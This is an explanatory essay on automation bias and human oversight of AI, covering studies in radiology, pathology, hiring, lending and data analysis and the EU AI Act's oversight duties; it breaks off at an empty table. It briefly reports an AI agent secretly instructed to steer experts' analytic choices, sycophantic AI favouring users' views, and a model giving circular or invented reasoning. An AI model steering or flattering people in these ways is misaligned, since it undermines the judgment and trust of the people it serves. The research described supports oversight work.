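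If an AI is right more often than a person, and the person cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, the person will get more decisions right by accepting every answer. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that this situation is now common. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time when diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans, and an AI was right 80% of the time. In baggage screening, face matching and simulated sports betting, people given AI advice have also done worse than if they had simply followed it.

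The article suggests several reasons. People responsible for a decision feel they ought to contribute something to it. They act as if the AI were less reliable than it is, even after seeing figures for its accuracy, and they may dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. In Klingbeil's game, however, people followed advice labelled as an AI's and were not significantly influenced by advice labelled as an expert's.

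It can be worth accepting fewer right answers if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the AI that is right 98% of the time makes errors that leave tumours untreated, while the reviewer's wrong overrides only send healthy patients for a second scan. For every 1,000 patients, the reviewer corrects 8 errors and causes about 29 unnecessary scans. The review does more good than harm if a missed tumour is more than about 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it surely is.

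People could also review only some of the cases. In-Mind opposes removing people altogether, because that would rule out doing better than the AI alone, and suggests letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the AI refers 100 cases, including 15 of the errors. The same reviewer would correct 6 errors and spoil 2 or 3 right answers, raising accuracy from 98% to about 98.3%, whereas reviewing all 1,000 cases would lower it to 95.9%. This gain depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to where its errors are.

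Deferring to the AI is often the better choice if somebody has measured its error rate on similar cases with known answers and the person has no relevant information that the AI lacks. A bank that has tracked thousands of past loans may meet these conditions. It also has to notice if they stop holding. If a recession raised the AI's error rate from 2% to 15%, a loan officer's review would become useful again, but an officer who no longer worked out any cases independently might be slow to notice the change.

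### Independent judgment

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as an external System 3, which can support a person's own thinking or replace it.

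Three experiments with 1,372 participants used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions determined whether the chatbot gave right or wrong answers.

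In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were correct 25 percentage points more often than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less often when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it led them to make an error.

Relying on the chatbot may still have been a good policy. If the same effects held however often the chatbot was right, access to it would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, and would raise it by 21 points if the chatbot was right 90% of the time. Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of how much thought people gave to an answer, because a person who checks and misses the error gets the same score as a person who never checks. But answers to questions like these are easy to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. People who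 accept a wrong answer they could rule out so quickly probably haven't looked at it closely.

The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for right answers and feedback after each question. Right advice made up for some of the accuracy people lost under time pressure and added to the gains from payment and feedback. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under all these conditions. Shaw and Nave think incentives and feedback may reduce surrender somewhat, but it persisted in both experiments. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, were less inclined to think hard, or scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

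Independent judgment includes recognising when one doesn't know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people declined to answer questions about small details in films. In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those who could ask an AI declined 3%. An earlier version with a live chatbot gave a similar result (36% and 6%). The drop was just as large when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

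Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. Those with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

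Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions, so someone used to good answers from chatbots had some reason to prefer the AI's answer to giving none. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement.

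A loan officer who can't decide about an applicant may ask for more documents or take the file to a colleague. If an AI system always supplies an answer, the officer may never ask for help, and the difficult files will look the same as the easy ones.

Such losses are harder to find in ordinary work. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 software developers before and after AI agents began contributing code to their projects. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as one would expect if they were surrendering their judgment. But the same changes occurred among 228 developers on projects without agents, so Awan attributes them to wider trends in the industry. Developers who worked with agents tested their code slightly more and wrote descriptions of their changes that were 76.8% longer.

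This is a reason not to blame AI agents for every decline in scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because the comparison group may have used AI assistants privately and an AI may have written some of the longer descriptions. Reviews can also get shorter without reviewers missing more errors.

### Private knowledge

In many jobs, the person knows something relevant that the AI does not. A loan officer may have heard from the applicant that morning that a temporary job has become permanent. The system's reasoning about last year's uneven income can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. Only the officer can notice this, and an officer who always defers to the system would not use what the applicant said.

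In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang tested whether showing people an AI's reasoning makes them use knowledge the AI lacks less. With advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 752 online participants each decided whether to hire each of 40 fictional candidates. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting someone. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have it.

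Participants decided on each candidate alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They were paid for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation. The others also saw the AI's reasoning, either one line of argument or three that reached the same conclusion.

The right answers came from a formula that gave personality fit the most weight. Each additional point of fit multiplied the odds of a candidate being a good hire by about 4.5, compared with about 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. If a candidate with a fit rating of 3 had a 20% chance of being a good hire, a candidate with the same education and experience but a fit rating of 5 would have about an 83% chance. The AI could give a careful argument for rejecting the second candidate based on education and experience, the only ratings it had, but a participant who also knew the fit rating should usually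 have overruled it.

| Displayed reasoning | Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | Agreement when the person also knew personality fit | Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less often once they knew something it didn't, and their decisions became much more accurate. But people who saw the AI's reasoning adjusted less, and their accuracy improved less. Longer reasoning did not make people agree with the AI significantly more than brief reasoning did.

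The participants had strong protections against automation bias. They had already committed to their own answer, and they knew exactly what the AI's reasoning left out. Park's readers had to find the gap themselves, while these participants only had to decide how much it mattered. Even so, an orderly argument about education and experience may have made those two ratings seem more important than they were.

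"Crowds out" is a strong term, since even the group with the longest reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the gain. Part of the difference also comes from the first 20 candidates. Chen, Gao and Liang report that displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people had no private knowledge, so the groups shown reasoning started from a higher level and had less to gain. Their final decisions on the later candidates were therefore worse by less than the 3.2-point difference between the gains of 18.2 and 15.0.

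The experiment was also simpler than real hiring. Participants saw personality fit as a number on the same scale as the other ratings, so they could easily weigh it against the AI's argument. A manager usually has only an impression from a conversation, which is harder to weigh against several paragraphs of reasoning, so more could be lost in real hiring. But an experienced manager may have more confidence in such impressions than online participants had in an invented rating.

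### Judgment calls without a right answer

Some decisions have no right answer. Suppose a loan applicant earned well for most of the year and almost nothing in two months. The bank could assess the loan on average income, which suits an applicant with savings, or on the worst months, which protects the bank if the savings run out. Both are reasonable, and the choice depends on how much risk the bank wants to take. The AI has no error rate on such a decision, so neither the concept of overreliance nor the formula for the value of review applies.

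Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an AI agent still make the judgment calls themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) explains that participants had to make four decisions about the analysis and then give a recommendation.

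| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare results, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare how results changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight the farms | Count every farm equally | Count farms by how much they produce |
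| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

The choice of productivity measure can determine the result. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity improvement of about 3–4%. Suppose the programme raised yields by 5% and operating costs by 4%. It would pass if the analyst measured yield per hectare, but fail if the analyst measured yield relative to costs, which would improve by only about 1%.

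For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, though the participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

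The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the programme when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .069). The agent could also affect the recommendation by influencing participants' earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned positions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With only 50 participants, this is weaker evidence than the 86% figure.

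In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of them probably had no opinion yet, because they were experienced in the method but new to the subject. A specialist in agriculture might have had firmer views about what to measure.

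The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The evidence is weaker for the claim in KIberblick's headline that the experts followed the agent without noticing. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people asked to justify a choice normally give reasons without saying who suggested them. The participants may have known where an argument came from and been convinced by it.

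Even so, a manager who read those justifications could not tell how much of the analysis the agent had decided. People can also misreport what influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on house listings. The prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

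Since both options were defensible, it isn't obvious that following the agent did any harm. Working with it may also have helped a lot. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. All 50 participants in the trial worked with the agent, so the unaided analyses must have come from other people, and the article does not say how comparable they were. But if the difference is anywhere near that large, a cooperative would be better off with an analysis that leans towards the agent's preferences than with one that contains a serious mistake.

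The loss is easier to see across many analyses. The coin flips determined which preferences each participant's agent had, but ordinary users of a model all get an agent with the same preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favour either side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If analysts at 50 cooperatives all used that agent, most of them might measure productivity the same way and reach similar conclusions. A government reading the 50 reports could take their agreement as strong evidence, even though it partly reflected one model's preferences.

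Other research suggests that talking to an AI can make people's choices more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and decisions in 30 areas. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Participants' choices still became more similar on average, so flattering each user's existing view doesn't necessarily preserve differences between users.

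Herdagdelen and colleagues gave the agent a side to argue, and an agent without that instruction might be less persuasive or more willing to present both options. They also used a single task with invented data, and registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the coin flips rule out the possibility that participants and the agent simply agreed on the best method. It supports Turner's concern that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

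### Arguing and evaluating

Having the AI argue and the person evaluate might seem a sensible division of labour, and a well-known theory of reasoning offers some support for it. *Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. When people produce arguments, they tend to look for support for what they already believe and settle for weak reasons, but they are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments, especially for conclusions they don't share.

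On this theory, reasoning works best in a discussion between people who disagree but want to find the right answer. Each person saves effort by arguing for one view, and the others look for flaws in it. This helps explain why a group can often solve a logic puzzle that most of its members would get wrong alone. People who reason alone have nobody to object, and may only become more confident in their first idea.

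If people are best at evaluating other people's arguments, they should be good at reviewing an AI's reasoning. In these experiments they often were not, but most of the experiments lacked a condition the theory requires. Marcoccia's participants received brief answers with little argument to evaluate. Many also had no answer of their own, so they had no disagreement with the AI to make them critical.

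The trial with Claude Code fits the theory better. The agent argued for one side, as a person with an opinion would, but in most decisions nobody argued for the other. The theory doesn't predict that a listener with no opinion will come up with the missing argument. It also allows for people changing their minds when they hear a good argument, so the 60% who switched sides may have been evaluating the arguments reasonably. But they lacked an equally good argument for the view they were giving up. The agent could have written one, since it argued for that view to other participants whose coin had landed the other way.

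The evidence from Park's readers is mixed. Disagreeing with an AI's verdict seems to have made them more critical of its reasoning, as the theory predicts, but hardly better at judging it.

The hiring experiment is the hardest for the theory to explain. Participants had an opinion, a financial reason to be right, and information that could expose the weakness in the AI's argument. They should have been demanding critics, yet seeing the argument made them agree with the AI more. The effect was small, about four percentage points, and participants still overruled the AI far more often once they knew about personality fit. So they did evaluate the reasoning critically, but less than they should have.

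One possible explanation is that participants could not reply to the AI. If a manager tells a colleague that a candidate was excellent in the interview, the colleague has to explain why education and experience matter more, or concede. Gemini's reasoning stayed the same whatever the participant knew, so the participant had to work out alone how the missing rating should change the conclusion. Chen, Gao and Liang propose studying systems that people can interrupt to ask whether the AI has considered something they know. This would help only people who recognise that their knowledge is relevant and can put it into words.

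## Expertise, responsibility and the law on human oversight

Hospitals, banks and lawmakers often count on a trained professional to catch an AI's mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether professionals do so comes from medicine.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Both groups rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right.

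The cause may not be specific to machines. The same paper describes an experiment in which people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate regardless of the label.

Doctors trained to use AI also make these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

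Physicians given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it was right only about 62% of the time on the three with them. According to the medical publication NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Plenty of bias remained after the course, but the trial cannot show whether the course reduced it, because every physician had taken it.

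In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), experts replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7%. More than half of the 28 experts had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate and a visual explanation of it. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

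The table gives the average distance from the true value, in percentage points.

| Estimates | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| All, without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| All, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| The 38 that wrong AI advice spoiled | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, with or without the time limit. The spoiled estimates were further off under time pressure, but there were only 19 in each half, and they varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI is better. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

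The 7% may overstate how often the AI misled the experts. They never estimated the same image twice without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two readings. If the true value was 30% and the AI's estimate was 20%, an expert who went from 27% to 23% would count as a case of automation bias. Estimates of cell percentages made by eye could easily vary by that much when the same person repeats them a fortnight later.

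Other doctors have resisted wrong advice much better. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases and people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. The untrained group trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. Incorrect advice did not mislead the doctors, who did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

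That protection was weaker when the doctors saw the AI's suggestion before making up their minds. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that they then deferred to it more, especially if it came with a language model's explanation. So expertise may protect doctors only if they have already formed a judgment. The physicians in Pakistan were free to consult ChatGPT before settling on a diagnosis, which may be one reason they did worse.

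### Doctors who reject right advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI's prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice (underreliance) reduced diagnostic performance more than following incorrect advice (overreliance). Underreliance was associated with participants being highly uncertain about their own readings.

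*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises what is evidently the published version, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right on 80% of the scans, so there were 40 opportunities to reject right advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. A hypothetical doctor who rejected 15% of the right advice and accepted 50% of the wrong advice would wrongly reject advice six times and wrongly accept it five times, despite being much better at recognising right advice than wrong. The finding is therefore about total harm, which is what matters to patients, and does not show that doctors are more prone to distrust than to overtrust.

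Annotations reduced underreliance and made participants more accurate, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading a scan unaided. If a doctor had an 80% chance of reading a scan correctly, that would raise it to about 88%. This is a benefit of explanations, but the figure covers only correct advice, where anything that makes doctors agree with the AI will help. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time.

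Other studies also find that doctors underuse good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals who made their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's, in six settings that included knee scans and heart traces. Ignoring good advice was both more common and more harmful than following bad advice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes research by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and overlooked how much the two overlapped. A radiologist and an AI that have read the same X-ray may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors in using the AI's information, most cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and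 rarely to both.

How much a professional gains or loses from AI advice also depends on how good the advice is. Rosbach's AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings. Even if every wrong prediction had led a pathologist to replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, there would have been about four times as many corrections as new errors.

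Experimenters such as Dratsch's group plant a much larger share of errors because they need enough to measure. Averages also don't show differences between doctors. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

### Reasons and responsibility

Even a professional who adds no accuracy may be useful by ensuring that somebody is responsible for the decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people can be responsible for a decision based on an AI's recommendation only if they have an explanation of that recommendation. They use "responsible" mainly to mean that it would be fitting to blame or praise the person.

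Baum and colleagues describe a company that uses an AI to screen and rank job applicants. The AI ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and gender, and automatically excludes her. There may be nobody to blame for this, because no person rejected her and the developers may not have been able to foresee the discrimination. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close such gaps partly for the sake of justice, and partly because people who can expect blame have a reason to be careful.

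One proposal is that Herbert, the human resources manager, should make the decision and the AI should only recommend. But people are to blame for something only if they understand what they are doing. If Herbert sees only a ranking, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. So he may be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. If he could see the AI's reasons, he could recognise a bad one and overrule the recommendation, and it would be fair to blame him if he didn't.

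Baum and colleagues also consider a person who has information the AI lacks. The AI's recommendation may be the best one given its own information, but terrible once the person's information is added. Without access to the AI's information, the person can't combine the two, and it seems wrong to blame them for the result.

The experiment on hiring and private knowledge tested a similar situation, and people who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of what only they knew. But those participants could already see the education and experience ratings that the AI was using, so its reasoning gave them an argument but no new facts. In Baum's case the explanation supplies the missing facts, so it could help more.

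Evidence from medicine also shows that people who are given reasons do not always use them well. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In another study, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

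Doctors sometimes reject an AI's advice because of the reasons it gives. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared several AI systems and ranked their final outputs. In 50 cases they rejected the reasoning of one system, OpenAI's o3, as circular or invented, and in 49 of these they did not rank its output first. For another system in the study, the figures imply that 33 of the 70 outputs physicians distrusted were wrong (47%), compared with 67 of the 245 they trusted (27%). Their distrust was therefore informative, but the other 37 outputs they distrusted were right.

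None of this refutes Baum and colleagues, who claim that responsibility requires access to reasons, not that reasons lead to good decisions. It is fair to blame someone who has the reasons and ignores them. But the explanation that makes Herbert answerable may also persuade him to agree, which weakens the hope that responsibility will make people careful.

The argument also depends on the AI's explanations being faithful. If April's race determined the ranking but the AI cited her lack of management experience, Herbert could confirm that lack from her CV and reject her in good conscience.

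Responsibility may not always require reasons. A doctor can answer for treating a patient on the basis of a blood test without being able to explain the chemistry, because the doctor knows how often the test is wrong. A good record might also be enough for someone to answer for a decision based on an AI's output.

### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a good record can be enough to justify deferring to an AI when it reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot check at all or within a reasonable time. They object to deference when the person has evidence that the AI is wrong. Their moral argument treats the two kinds of automation bias differently.

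Weak bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, is a form of negligence when the stakes are high. The person means no harm but exposes others to a risk that reasonable care would have avoided. For example, a loan officer is negligent if they have time to open the bank statements but approve a label without doing so.

Strong bias needs a different explanation because the person has seen the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose AI system classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist notices that the lump has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs, and concludes that the lump is probably not benign. The radiologist still sends the patient home without follow-up because the system seems the better authority.

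Jovchevski and colleagues argue first that this interferes with the radiologist's autonomy, meaning the ability to act on one's own beliefs and values. The radiologist believes the patient needs more tests but acts as though the opposite were true. They concede that this argument doesn't cover everyone. A radiologist who is unsure, and who sincerely believes the system is more reliable, acts consistently by following it.

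For these cases they point out that autonomy also includes the ability to revise one's beliefs. One wrong output need not lower a person's trust in a good system. But people who repeatedly give up right judgments for the system's wrong ones, and never trust it any less, are not using that ability. It is hard to say how many errors should lower their trust, especially as doctors often don't learn how a case turned out.

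Even doctors who learn whether their patients recovered may not revise their beliefs. Хусаинов (2026), in *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI told them whether each fictional patient belonged to a group likely to respond to the drug, and after each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the AI's classification when the results indicated that it was wrong. In one experiment they failed to recognise that the drug did not work at all. Learning from a series of fictional patients is difficult, so some of these doctors may have been confused rather than deferential to the AI.

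Another argument is that hospitals are partly responsible for strong automation bias among their doctors. If a hospital requires a written justification for overriding the AI but not for agreeing with it, doctors will override it less. They then get less practice at judging cases and may stop believing they have the standing to decide.

The second main charge is that strong bias conflicts with a duty to exercise judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues think that when a decision could kill or seriously harm someone, the person who makes it must be able to justify it with reasons about that particular case. The fact that a system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but not a reason specific to one patient's lump. They consider a wrong decision based on such general trust more troubling than the same decision by a machine with open authority to decide, because the person was there to treat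 the AI's output as open to question.

A patient might reply that they would rather have the right diagnosis than a doctor who exercises judgment. If radiologists who overrule the AI in such cases are usually wrong, then insisting that they exercise judgment harms the patients it is meant to respect. Jovchevski and colleagues' concession about reliable systems covers only part of this objection, because the radiologist had contrary evidence and could have ordered more tests.

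Much depends on whether the AI has already taken that evidence into account. The spiky edges are visible in the scan the system analysed. It may have misread them, but its measured error rate includes such misreadings. If the system saw only the scan, the smoking history is new information, and the system's past accuracy does not show that it would have reached the same answer with that history. The case for a duty to exercise judgment is strongest when the radiologist has evidence that the system lacked. When both have seen the same evidence, the hospital can check how often radiologists are right to overrule the system.

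People can also defer to AI for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable, but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the risks to themselves. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American prescription-monitoring system, may be labelled "overprescribers" and even lose their licences. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong would still have a personal reason to follow it.

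### Feeling responsible

Whether people feel responsible for a decision also depends on how much the AI leaves them to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation the screen showed six possible actions, and participants could choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action remained available until the last flight, when the drone crashed whatever participants did.

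Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had understood the situation less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from each other. Participants with one action did not hold the developer any more responsible than the others did.

The study does not show how wrong advice affects responsibility, because the support failed for everyone on the last flight and the groups differed only in how much choice they had. It also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. For example, everyone who had a choice felt responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented.

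Restricting the choice made decisions more accurate only when it left a single action. The AI was always right until the last flight, so participants did best when they had nothing useful to add. They could still reject the one remaining action, but across all groups people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call the option to reject a pseudo-choice when it cannot solve the problem. A loan officer who could override the system only by leaving the application undecided would have a similar choice.

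### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), these include diagnostic systems. High-risk systems also include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the loan officer's would normally count. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers amended the timetable that year, so a duty in the text may not yet apply to every system.

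Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

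The provision reflects the fact that putting a person in the process is not enough, but people who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate a language model's output critically, and Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and that the gauges could not. Both groups still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment included a comparison group without this awareness, so it may have helped somewhat, but a large problem clearly remained.

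It is also hard to see how a regulator would check for awareness. A developer could put a warning about automation bias in the manual, and a hospital could have every doctor sign a statement that they had read it, but neither step would show whether the doctors catch more errors. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that automation bias threatens the purpose of human oversight in practice, and that designers must structure the person's role to keep them actively involved. The paper also describes accountability when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient as an unresolved legal and philosophical question.

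Faas and colleagues agree with earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act, because a person with no real alternative cannot prevent harm or fairly take the blame for it. They also question whether the law should require a human overseer at all when a safe design leaves that person with nothing useful to do. In such cases, the overseer may become a scapegoat for errors they could not prevent.

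The wording of the duty on awareness is also one-sided, because it mentions overreliance but not underreliance. In the brain-scan study, underreliance did more harm, so warnings that made those doctors more suspicious of the AI in general could have led them to miss more bleeding. The duty to help overseers understand a system's capacities could correct this if developers take it to include evidence of when the system deserves trust.

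Regulators would find it easier to enforce a duty they could measure. They could require a developer or hospital to test overseers on cases with known answers, including some where the AI's recommendation is wrong, and to report both the overreliance rate and the underreliance rate. A bank under the same duty would have to show that its loan officers correct more errors than they introduce when they review the system's decisions.

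## Interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer

Warning people about automation bias does not reliably prevent it, so some designers add steps to the interface that make people think before accepting advice. A loan officer might have to enter a decision before seeing the system's decision, or answer a question before approving the system's label. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" prompt doctors to reconsider their first impression.

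### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the founding experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

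Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed its confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs. In the first, they made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In the second, the advice appeared after 30 seconds, during which they saw the meal and a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

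| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
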